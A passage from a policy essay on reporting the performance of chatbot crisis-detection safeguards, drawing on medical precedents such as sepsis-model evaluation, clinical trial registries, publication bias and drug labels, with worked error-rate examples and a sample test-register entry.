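The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model had enough data to score them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there, not 60%. The device summary must account for every participant so that readers can see this kind of gap.

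Reported performance also depends on what is counted. In Oregon, 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, but only 2% of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of the onset of sepsis. A chatbot deployer can likewise count either messages or conversations. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 2% of harmless conversations with 20 messages.

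### From error rates to numbers of people

Suppose the deployer of the example chatbot makes its detector more sensitive than either setting described earlier. The detector now misses 5% of dangerous conversations instead of 20%, and its false alarm rate rises from 0.4% to 2%.

Of the 10,000 dangerous conversations each month, the safeguard catches 9,500 and misses 500. It also flags 2% of the 990,000 harmless ones, producing 19,800 false alerts. So 9,500 of the 29,300 alerts, or 32%, are correct.

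This result surprises many people, because a detector that is right 95% of the time about dangerous conversations and 98% of the time about harmless ones seems very accurate. The explanation is the base rate. There are 99 times as many harmless conversations as dangerous ones, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of false alerts. In a general chatbot, where danger is rarer, the same detector would do much worse on this measure:

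| Each month, out of 1,000,000 conversations | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 9,500 | 950 |
| Missed | 500 | 50 |
| False alerts | 19,800 | 19,980 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 32% | 4.5% |

Whether 32% is acceptable depends on what an alert does. Compared with the earlier sensitive setting, the detector catches 1,500 more dangerous conversations a month and produces 15,800 more false alerts. If an alert only displays a helpline banner, the extra detections probably justify the extra false alerts. If it notifies a relative, more than two-thirds of the notifications would be mistaken, and people might stop confiding in the chatbot. A summary should therefore include both error rates, the base rate, and what happens after an alert.

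### How much a test result can prove

The deployer's 5% miss rate is an estimate from a test in which the detector caught, say, 190 of 200 dangerous conversations. By Wilson's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, the 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from about 91% to 97%, so the detector could plausibly miss from 270 to 900 dangerous conversations a month. If it had caught 1,900 of 2,000, the range would narrow to about 410 to 600.

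A perfect score also leaves doubt about the true miss rate. A detector that misses 1% of dangerous conversations would still have about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). So a test with no failures in 300 conversations can't rule out a miss rate of about 1%, or 100 people a month. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of the highest miss rate that a perfect score can't rule out.

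These calculations assume that the test conversations are independent. Testers often write one story and vary it, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with their emergencies, and versions of the same story tend to fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of versions per story and r measures how strongly their results are correlated. If the 200 conversations are 50 stories in four versions, and r is 0.2, they provide only as much information as 125 independent conversations. The range widens to between about 230 and 1,030 misses a month.

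The base rate is also an estimate. If it is as uncertain as the Ash audit's, the true number of dangerous conversations could be from 4,000 to 22,000 a month.

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change with another batch of similar test conversations, but no formula corrects for unrealistic tests. If real users hint at suicide while the scripted users state it outright, the true miss rate could lie far outside the interval. Each interval in a summary should therefore appear next to the description of the test cases.

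### Repeated tries

A chatbot can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. To measure how much this matters, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

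The usual score is the share of individual answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

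The second score is stricter because one wrong answer fails the whole set. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its ordinary score is 83%. But only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those six answers avoid the wrong one, so its score for four correct answers in a row is 33%.

The method and the finding about variants apply to crisis conversations, but the figures don't, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and most of the errors came from misreading images. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a set of four variants, it usually failed on only one. A safeguard that passes one wording of a cry for help may therefore fail on another that the tester considers equivalent.

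Repeating each test also separates two kinds of failure that a single miss rate combines. Suppose 5% of dangerous conversations go undetected. If the misses are random, a person who returns to the chatbot ten times in distress has a 40% chance of being missed at least once, but the detector will almost certainly detect the danger in another conversation. If the detector always misses the same people, such as those who write in a private code, 5% of users in danger never get the banner. In the benchmark, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

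Any summary should also state how testers counted refused or blocked prompts and how much reasoning the model did before answering. Kelly and colleagues treated refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%, whereas *AIR-BENCH Live* counted blocked prompts as safe. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell by 18 to 20 points when the researchers set reasoning to low. Because less reasoning costs less, a deployer might test its chatbot at the highest setting and run it at a lower one. The test should use the same setting as the live product.

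### Long conversations, languages and ages

Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the deployer's summary should separately report how often the detector catches danger that is plain in the first message and how often it catches danger that emerges only gradually.

Each language also needs its own entry. Suppose 50 of the example chatbot's 200 test conversations are in Spanish and the rest are in English, and the detector misses six of the Spanish conversations and four of the English ones. The overall miss rate is still 5%, but it is 12% in Spanish and under 3% in English. If a quarter of the dangerous conversations are in Spanish, Spanish speakers account for 300 of the 500 people missed each month.

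Small groups give imprecise results. Six misses out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 24%. Similarly, if the detector misses three of 40 conversations with teenagers and seven of 160 with adults, the observed rate is higher for teenagers (7.5% against 4.4%), but the ranges of plausible true rates overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. The device summary handles this well because it includes a statement of whether the study was large enough to compare groups. A deployer that wants to claim its safeguard works equally well for teenagers should have to test enough of them to find out whether it does.

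### A standard test that produces a card

Products are easier to compare when companies run the same test. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) provides a free one for conversations about suicide. Researchers at Spring Health, a mental health company, designed it with practising clinicians and suicide prevention experts.

An AI model plays 100 fictional users, 90 at low, medium or high risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot being tested. A second AI model then judges each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the proper limits of an AI. The judge answers up to 35 short questions, mostly yes-or-no, starting with the most serious failures. Readers can therefore see which behaviour caused a bad rating.

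For each of the five points, the card shows how many conversations the judge rated as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful, or not relevant. These 20 numbers are harder to advertise than a single score but much more useful to someone looking for weaknesses. The AI judge's ratings matched clinicians' ratings about as well as clinicians' ratings matched each other (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that testing one company's model costs about $220, so cost is a poor reason not to run the test.

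The test has gaps that a deployer would have to fill. It covers only the text of the replies, so the example chatbot would get no credit for its helpline banner. It includes only 20 conversations with users at no risk, so a chatbot that raised no false alarms in them could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 14%. The test is in English and reflects life in the United States, and Belli and colleagues warn against simply machine-translating it. The fictional users are public, so a company could train its model on them. It could also run the test several times and publish the best result. A rule could sensibly require such a card as one entry in the summary, alongside the deployer's own tests of the complete product.

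### A one-page summary for the example chatbot

The table below adapts the device summary to the example chatbot. All entries are invented. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The version identifier is a public label for the exact combination of model, instructions and safeguards that the deployer tested.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Wellbeing and health chatbot, version identifier 2026-11-A, with all safeguards on and the same settings as the live product |
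| Intended use | Everyday questions about mood, sleep and health from people aged 13 or over in the US, in English or Spanish |
| Do not rely on it for | Emergencies, decisions to change prescribed medicine, or conversations in other languages (not measured) |
| What the safeguard does | A detector reads the user's messages and shows a helpline banner. No person reads the conversation |
| How the deployer tested it | 200 scripted dangerous conversations, each run six times. Clinicians also read 6,000 random conversations from a limited release and found 60 dangerous ones |
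| Detector's miss rate, scripted | 10 of 200, or 5% (2.7% to 9.0%). Pass mark: 8% |
| Detector's miss rate, real use | 4 of 60, or 6.7% (2.6% to 15.9%) |
| By how the danger appears | Plain in the first message: 2 of 100 missed. Emerges gradually: 8 of 100 missed |
| By language | English: 4 of 150 missed, or 2.7% (1.0% to 6.7%). Spanish: 6 of 50 missed, or 12% (5.6% to 23.8%) |
| By age | 13 to 17: 3 of 40 missed. Adults: 7 of 160 missed. The test was too small to compare them |
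| Complete product | Neither the banner nor the reply offered help in 12 of 1,200 runs (1%). All 12 came from the same four conversations |
| False alarm rate | 119 of 5,940 harmless real conversations, or 2% (1.7% to 2.4%) |
| Expected each month | 10,000 dangerous conversations, of which the detector misses about 500 (270 to 900, from the scripted tests). 19,800 false alerts. 32% of alerts are real |
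| Standard test | VERA-MH, 200 conversations in English, with the full card attached |
| Known failures | Misses some Spanish idioms for suicide, and hints spread over many messages |
| Who did the testing | The deployer's staff ran the tests. Two outside clinicians, paid by the deployer, marked the conversations |
| Why the deployer released it | An unneeded banner does little harm, so two false alerts for each real one are acceptable. The miss rate in Spanish is not, so Spanish-language users see the helpline at all times until it improves |

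## Registering safeguard tests in advance and the precedent of clinical trial registries

The 5% miss rate in the example chatbot's summary is informative only if the deployer would also have published a bad result. A deployer that runs ten tests and publishes only the best result can mislead readers with an accurate number. Drug companies did something similar for decades, and medicine responded by requiring them to register each trial publicly before it began. The same approach could work for safeguard tests, but it would need much shorter deadlines and a better incentive than US trial law provides, since the government has never imposed the fines that law allows.

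### How trial results become too good

The organisation responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, can make a drug look better without falsifying anything. It can run several trials and publish only the successful ones. It can also measure many outcomes in one trial, such as mood, sleep and anxiety, and present whichever came out best as the main one.

A useless drug is more likely to appear beneficial by chance when a trial measures more outcomes. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than 5% of the time. Half of these chance results favour the drug, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome. With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one such benefit is 22%.

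A registry makes the sponsor choose before it has any data:

1. Before enrolling the first patient, the sponsor enters the trial's design, who can take part, the main outcome and the timetable. The trial gets a public number.
2. The sponsor can edit the entry while the trial runs, but the registry keeps every earlier version.
3. The sponsor posts the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether or not they favour the drug.
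4. Anyone can compare the results with the original entry, or look for trials that have no results.

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry and the largest in the world, opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in 2005, and *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that registrations rose by 73% within five months.

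A 2007 US law then required registration of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) points out that the law is looser than the editors' rule because it allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. The law also doesn't require a complete plan for analysing the data.

### Evidence that sponsors hid unfavourable trials

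To get a drug approved, a company must give the FDA the results of all its later-stage trials, including those it never publishes. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA's files with the results published in medical journals. Erick Turner and colleagues did this in 2008 for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such studies. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that conveyed a positive result. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did.

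The comparison can't show whether companies kept the missing trials to themselves or journals rejected them. The effect on a doctor choosing a drug is the same either way, but the two causes may need different remedies. A registry that also holds results deals with both, because no editor has to accept the results.

### What changed after registration began

Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, seven (47%) were published with their results reported honestly, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, on a standard scale where the newer drugs' true average effect was 0.24.

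Of the 15 unsuccessful trials listed in the paper, eight have a registry number. Six of those eight were published honestly, and the other two appeared only in a combined article with a favourable headline. Of the seven trials without a number, one was published honestly and six were never published. The difference is large, but five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, and a registry number doesn't prove that the sponsor registered the trial before it began.

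Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit the new rules with much of the improvement, but accept that it might have happened without them. By then, companies had faced lawsuits over hidden antidepressant trials, and researchers had started to rank them publicly on transparency. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a company may find it harder to hide a large trial.

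*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a larger change across 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Sponsors had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

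Kaplan and Irvin then checked what researchers could have claimed from the later trials without declaring a main outcome. Twelve of the 25 trials showed a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If these did not include the two successful trials, researchers could have reported a benefit in 14 of the 25 (56%), almost exactly the share before 2000.

The fall coincides with the start of registration, but that doesn't prove registration caused it, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim it does. Every trial after 2000 was registered and none before was, so we can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes between the two periods. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations more firmly. For instance,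 tougher comparisons are unlikely to explain the fall, because sponsors compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods.

Another problem with the timing is that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them must have registered partway through. If registration made the difference, it often did so by preventing sponsors from changing the outcome at publication, rather than by committing them to one from the start.

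*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

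Oostrom found no sign that manufacturers designed their trials differently in ways she could measure, such as dose, length or type of patient. Most of the gap came from unpublished trials, and it shrank when she included them. It was also significantly smaller after the editors' rule, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. This evidence is also suggestive, because disclosure norms were changing at the same time. But comparing the same drugs rules out the possibility that companies funded trials of better drugs.

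Decker and Ottaviani looked for signs of manipulation in trial results. Without manipulation, results should be spread smoothly across the threshold for statistical significance. An unexplained jump in the number that barely pass suggests that researchers tried several analyses or withheld results that narrowly missed. In 10,120 results on the main outcomes of 4,810 drug trials, the jump appeared only in trials whose sponsors had registered late. The difference persisted among trials by the same sponsor, so it doesn't just reflect more careful companies registering earlier.

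Decker and Ottaviani cite two less encouraging studies. Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015) found no evidence that the journals' rule reduced publication bias. Brodeur and colleagues (2022) found that registration did not reduce signs of manipulation in economics experiments, but that a complete analysis plan did. An AI test register should therefore require the scoring rules as well as the name of the test.

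Registration has probably made unfavourable results harder to hide, though nobody has shown by how much. No country randomly assigned sponsors to register, and every before-and-after comparison covers years when attitudes also changed.

### Switched outcomes and missing results

Sponsors can register one outcome for a trial and publish another. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that in 31% of 147 published trials with a main outcome properly registered in advance, the published main outcome differed from the registered one. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, later checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported all their outcomes as planned. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and 23 of the letters were published.

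*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* reports that the FDA considered 52 of 105 antidepressant trials negative or questionable. Only the FDA's files revealed that journal articles had made ten of these trials appear positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one.

A registry entry protects readers only if somebody compares it with the published result. For AI tests, software could do most of the comparison if the entry and the disclosure used the same headings.

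Many sponsors also post results late or not at all. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the US law and found that 64% had reported results, 41% within the one-year limit. FDA figures from April 2026 show that results were missing for 29.6% of trials that the law very probably covers. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't reveal which years it had examined. An independent tracker puts the share at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. The three estimates use different methods, but reporting seems to have improved since 2020.

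Reporting speed has improved less clearly. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* gives a median time to posting results of 29 months for trials that began in 2007 and 10 months for those that began in 2020. The later figure is probably too favourable, because a trial from 2020 could count only if it had already finished and reported. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the average time for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 was still over the one-year limit.

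Europe has a similar problem. Sponsors there post only 48% of results on time, according to Pkhakadze (2026) in *Key Finding*, and the European Medicines Agency is only now moving to enforce the rules. In France, registries held results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Deliberate concealment therefore can't be the whole explanation. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency, argues that academics have little career incentive to write up a treatment that didn't work.

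As of late November 2026, the US government had apparently never fined anyone for failing to report trial results. The maximum fine is now $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, or about $5.5 million for a year's delay. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices of noncompliance and no penalties. The agency sent two more letters in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). When campaigners petitioned for fines, the FDA refused, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

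The few notices seem to work. UAEM, the student-founded group behind the petition, says that recipients of the notices sent by the time it wrote had usually submitted the missing results. In March 2026 the FDA tried an easier method and emailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. No one has yet published a count of the results submitted in response.

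TranspariMED blames the lack of enforcement partly on how the law is drafted. The FDA has to study each trial's file to decide whether the law covers it, which takes too long to do for thousands of trials. A test register should avoid this by using a condition that anyone can check, such as whether the deployer has published a figure from the test.

### How choosing the best test inflates a safeguard score

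Suppose the example chatbot's detector really misses 10% of dangerous conversations. The deployer has set a maximum miss rate of 8% and tests the detector on 200 scripted conversations. If the detector fails, the deployer writes 200 new conversations of the same difficulty and tries again without changing the product. It publishes only the best result.

| Tests run | Average miss rate published | Chance of passing at least once |
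|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 69% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 90% |
| 20 | 6.2% | 99% |

A deployer that ran ten tests would typically report that its detector misses about 690 people a month, when it actually misses 1,000. The confidence interval would not correct this, because it is calculated as if the deployer had run only one test. Twenty tests would cost about $4,400 at the price of a VERA-MH run, probably less than improving the detector.

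The same thing happens by accident when a deployer compares ten versions of a detector and releases the one with the best score. Choosing the top scorer is sensible, since some versions may be better than others, but its score will usually overstate its performance, even if all ten are equally good. If the deployer tests all ten on the same 200 conversations, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the score will be less inflated. The deployer can correct for this by testing the chosen version once more on new conversations and publishing that result.

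Changing the outcome a test measures can distort its score far more than luck can. The Ash audit and the dispute over ChatGPT Health both showed that a failure rate can change greatly with the definition of failure or the answer format. A deployer that could choose these after seeing the results would not need twenty tries to get a favorable score.

### Proposals to register AI tests

Researchers have begun to propose registering AI experiments, mostly those in academic papers. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that registration should be mandatory and notes that AI conferences and journals don't require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals encourage or require it, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. A regulator reading a deployer's miss rate would find that question just as useful.

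Two reporting standards come closer to what a disclosure rule needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers how model reports address chemical and biological dangers. At a minimum, a developer must state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it had registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether the makers of a test published a dated design before building it.

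Neither standard requires registration, and a developer can meet *STREAM*'s minimum without it. Both also apply to individual reports, so a reader of one report can't discover a second test that the company never reported, a problem that a public list solves.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system that generates personalised content, fixed its test data, scoring rules and stopping point in advance, limited how many times the system could be modified, and kept the failed attempts. Once the researchers had seen the test data, they could not tune a new version on them and still present its score as independent evidence. A deployer should follow the same rule with its test conversations.

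### A test register entry for the example chatbot

The deployer would submit the entry below before running the scripted test in its one-page summary. All the details are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date entered | November 2, 2026, before the first run |
| Product | Wellbeing and health chatbot, version identifier 2026-11-A, with all safeguards on and the same settings as the live product |
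| Test | 200 new scripted conversations with signs of suicidal risk, 150 in English and 50 in Spanish. In half, the danger is plain in the first message. In the other half, it emerges gradually |
| Main outcome | Share of the 200 conversations that the detector fails to flag in at least one of six runs |
| Pass mark | 8% or lower |
| Other outcomes | Miss rate by language, by age and by how the danger appears. Share of all 1,200 runs in which neither the banner nor the reply offers help |
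| Who marks the results | Two outside clinicians, paid by the deployer |
| Permitted exclusions | Runs that a technical fault interrupts. The deployer repeats them and reports how many there were |
| Number of tries | One. This is the third registered test of the detector. Version 2026-09-A missed 13% and version 2026-10-A missed 9.5%, so both failed |
| If the test fails | The deployer does not release the version, and posts the result anyway |
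| Results due | The day of release or December 2, 2026, whichever comes first |

The summary gives the 5% miss rate, and the register also shows the two earlier failures, so a reader can judge whether the third result was luck. If all three versions missed 10% of dangerous conversations, the chance that any of them would score 5% or better is about 2%. The deployer has therefore probably improved its detector, and the earlier failures make its claim more convincing.

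The entry also prevents the deployer from switching outcomes unnoticed. The complete product failed to offer help in only 1% of runs, and a marketing department might prefer to advertise that number. The figure is useful, but the entry shows that the deployer had chosen the detector's miss rate as its main outcome.

A deployer should be allowed to quote a miss rate in its summary, its advertising or its reports to a regulator only if it registered the test in advance. Journal editors set a similar condition for publishing clinical trials, which sponsors wanted, and registrations jumped within months. This rule is also easier to apply than a duty to register every test, because a regulator can look up a published figure in the register but can't see a test that nobody mentioned. However, Turner and colleagues note that many journals still publish trials whose sponsors registered late or not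 at all.

A deployer could avoid the condition by publishing no results, so the rule would have to work together with the compulsory entries in the summary, including the miss rate.

### Objections to a test register

The register only needs to include the tests that a deployer publishes or uses to justify a release. Developers run many more tests while building a product, sometimes several a day, and requiring them to register every one would overwhelm readers and discourage testing. US trial law similarly exempts the earliest phase of drug trials. The example chatbot would have perhaps one or two entries per release.

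That exemption would let a deployer test its detector privately on the 200 conversations until it passed, and only then register the test. Using new conversations for each registered test would make this less useful, and an outside group could keep them from the deployer until the entry is public. A fixed public test such as VERA-MH can't use new conversations, so the deployer should have to state how many times it has already run the test on any version of the product.

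The speed of model releases is a weaker objection to advance registration than it sounds. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a test plan before the models it would test existed. After trying 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, the researchers fixed the data, settings, scoring rules and exclusions on March 25, 2026. They then applied the plan to six later releases, from Grok 4.20 to Claude Opus 4.8. A deployer could likewise write one plan and reuse it for each new version, changing little more than the version identifier and the conversations.

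The deadlines have to change. A drug trial takes months or years, so a sponsor gains little from a 21-day grace period. But a safeguard test can take an afternoon, and a deployer could run dozens in that time before deciding which one to register, so there should be no grace period. A year is also too long to wait for results, since the August 2025 version of GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default for only seven weeks. If a dangerous fault needs an urgent fix, the deployer should be able to release the fix immediately, write "not measured" in its summary, and register a test to run afterwards.

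A better reason for caution is that published test conversations could teach people how to evade a detector, and a company could train its model on them. But the register needs only a description of the conversations and a digital fingerprint of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes a word, so an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that it is the one the deployer registered. If even the description is sensitive, the deployer could file the entry with a trusted outside body, as *STREAM* allows.

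Companies may also worry that an entry would reveal a product before its launch. The register could keep such an entry sealed until release, but should publish it after six months even if the deployer has cancelled the product. Otherwise the public would never learn about the versions that failed their tests.

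## Writing a notice for users and the precedent of drug labels

Few people will open a test register, or even a one-page summary, before asking a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine, so users need a notice of a few sentences. Drug labels are the closest precedent, because regulators have spent decades trying to fit a medicine's risks into something that doctors and patients will read. Experiments show that most people can understand numbers in a short table. It is much less clear whether the numbers change what people do, and one prominent warning may have done harm.

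### The layers of a drug label

The longest part of a US drug label is the full prescribing information, which manufacturers write for health professionals. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as long and hard to navigate. It has 17 standard sections, and the results on how well the drug works are in the fourteenth, separate from the safety results.

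A drug label opens with a short summary called Highlights. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the summary to begin with a statement that it does not include all the information needed to use the drug safely. The summary must also list each major change to the label for at least a year.

The FDA can require a boxed warning, often called a black box warning, for a drug that may kill or seriously injure patients. Its heading is in capitals and includes the word "WARNING", and the version in the label's Highlights section can't exceed 20 lines.

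Some drugs also come with a Medication Guide for patients. The Code of Federal Regulations reserves these guides for drugs that the FDA considers a serious and significant public health concern. The guides focus on harms and usually omit how much the drug helps. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, called them "remarkably nonquantitative", according to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*. FDA's *Medication Guides* (2023) proposed a standard one-page guide for prescription drugs that people take at home. The agency was still reviewing comments in July 2026, according to FDA's *Patient Medication Information (PMI)*.

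A drug's manufacturer writes the label, and the FDA reviews and approves the wording, as the Dartmouth physicians Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) point out in *The Drug Facts Box*. Many doctors and patients assume that the FDA writes it.

The FDA can require a drug's label to warn about an unapproved use if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for that use and it carries a significant risk. This labelling rule would suit chatbots particularly well, because a company can state that its general chatbot isn't for medical advice while millions of people ask it about their symptoms. A disclosure rule should cover how people actually use a product, not just the uses its terms of service permit.

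### What gets lost between the review and the label

FDA reviewers spend up to a year on the evidence for a new drug and then write up their findings, including their doubts. These reviews are public but often run to hundreds of pages, so doctors rely on the label. Schwartz and Woloshin found serious omissions in several labels. The one for Zometa, a drug for dangerously high calcium levels in cancer patients, warned that a higher, unapproved dose damaged the kidneys. It did not mention that the death rate in the trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose. The label for a 23 mg version of the dementia drug Aricept did not mention that the FDA's medical and statistical reviewers had both recommended against approval.

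The FDA's guidance encourages some of these gaps by suggesting less detail when a result, such as a change in a depression score, doesn't translate easily into everyday benefit. The label for Abilify, which some patients add to an antidepressant, stated only that the drug did better than a placebo. A doctor would want to know that, in the trials, Abilify produced a clinically important improvement in an additional 11% of patients and akathisia, a severe restlessness, in an additional 21%.

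More recent labels have the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of labels for new cancer drugs, which left out more than half of the doubts that the agency's own reviewers thought important.

A deployer could lose information in the same way when it shortens its test summary to a notice. The example chatbot's detector misses 5% of dangerous conversations overall, but 12% of those in Spanish. A notice that gave only the 5% figure would be accurate, but would leave out what a Spanish speaker most needs to know. A rule should require the notice to include the product's most serious known failure and to take every figure from the published summary, so that anyone can compare the two.

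### What readers understand and remember

Schwartz and Woloshin's alternative to the label is the drug facts box, a one-page table for one use of a drug. It shows how often each good and bad outcome occurs with and without the drug. In a 2009 trial, they randomly assigned people to see drug advertisements with or without the box. In a later trial, everyone saw boxes, but some also briefly explained why a better laboratory result may not mean better health and why less is known about the safety of new drugs.

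| What participants had to choose | Participants | With the addition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of two heartburn drugs (box added) | 231 | 68% | 31% |
| A drug that prevents heart attacks over one that only lowers cholesterol (explanation added) | 2,944 | 71% | 59% |
| An older drug over an equally effective new one (explanation added) | 2,944 | 53% | 34% |

These are large effects for so little text. But the choices were hypothetical, and Schwartz and Woloshin held shares in Informulary, a drug information company they had founded. Another team's randomised survey, *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects*, supports the general idea. People understood side effects better with the formats it tested, which included facts boxes, than with a standard leaflet.

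In 2010 Congress asked the FDA whether to require standard numerical summaries in drug advertising. The agency ran three studies, described in *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*. Adding percentages helped people recall a drug's benefits and risks, but in the study that measured attitudes, they did not change what people thought of the drug or whether they intended to take it.

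The two sets of results may be compatible. Schwartz and Woloshin asked people to choose between two drugs, and numbers are most useful for comparing options. Someone who already has a chatbot open usually isn't comparing it with another one. Users who read an error rate in the notice may therefore learn what the safeguards miss without becoming more careful.

A notice can inform users only if they read it. *Opportunities for Improving Patient and Provider Engagement About Medication Information* (2025) reports research by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA. In the foundation's national poll, 58% of people said they typically read the insert that comes with their medicine. In its group discussions, more than half of the 30 participants admitted that they didn't read all the information they received, and some threw it away immediately.

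People also overestimate how much they understand. The 21 patients in the focus groups rated their own understanding at 4 out of 5 on average, but the 10 health professionals rated their patients' at 2.55. When the researchers asked patients to find specific facts about their own medicines, many missed important details. One woman discovered that she had been eating a food she was supposed to avoid. The groups were small, but asking people to find facts is a much better test than asking them whether a leaflet is clear. A deployer should test its notice in the same way.

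### Whether warnings change behaviour

In 2012 Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of the effects of FDA drug warnings. Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, while others had delayed effects or none. When the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely, monitoring usually rose only modestly and for a short time, but doctors prescribed less of the drug. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescriptions for other groups too. Repeated warnings tended to have larger but slower effects.

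The FDA could often reduce the use of a drug but had more trouble getting doctors to use it carefully. A chatbot notice has the harder aim of getting people to seek other help in certain situations while they continue to use the chatbot for everything else.

Written information about a drug deters people in some cases but not in others. *Role of Information Anxiety and Information Load* describes an early study in which leaflets did not lead patients to return more prescriptions or report more side effects. But Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw mock advertisements with prominent figures for severe side effects thought the drug riskier and less effective, and were less likely to consider using it. The effect evidently depends on what the text contains and how prominent it is.

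### The dispute over the antidepressant warning

In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. It required a boxed warning in January 2005 and extended the warning to young adults in May 2007, according to The Hospitalist. In the trials the FDA had pooled, about 4% of young patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, and none died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely.

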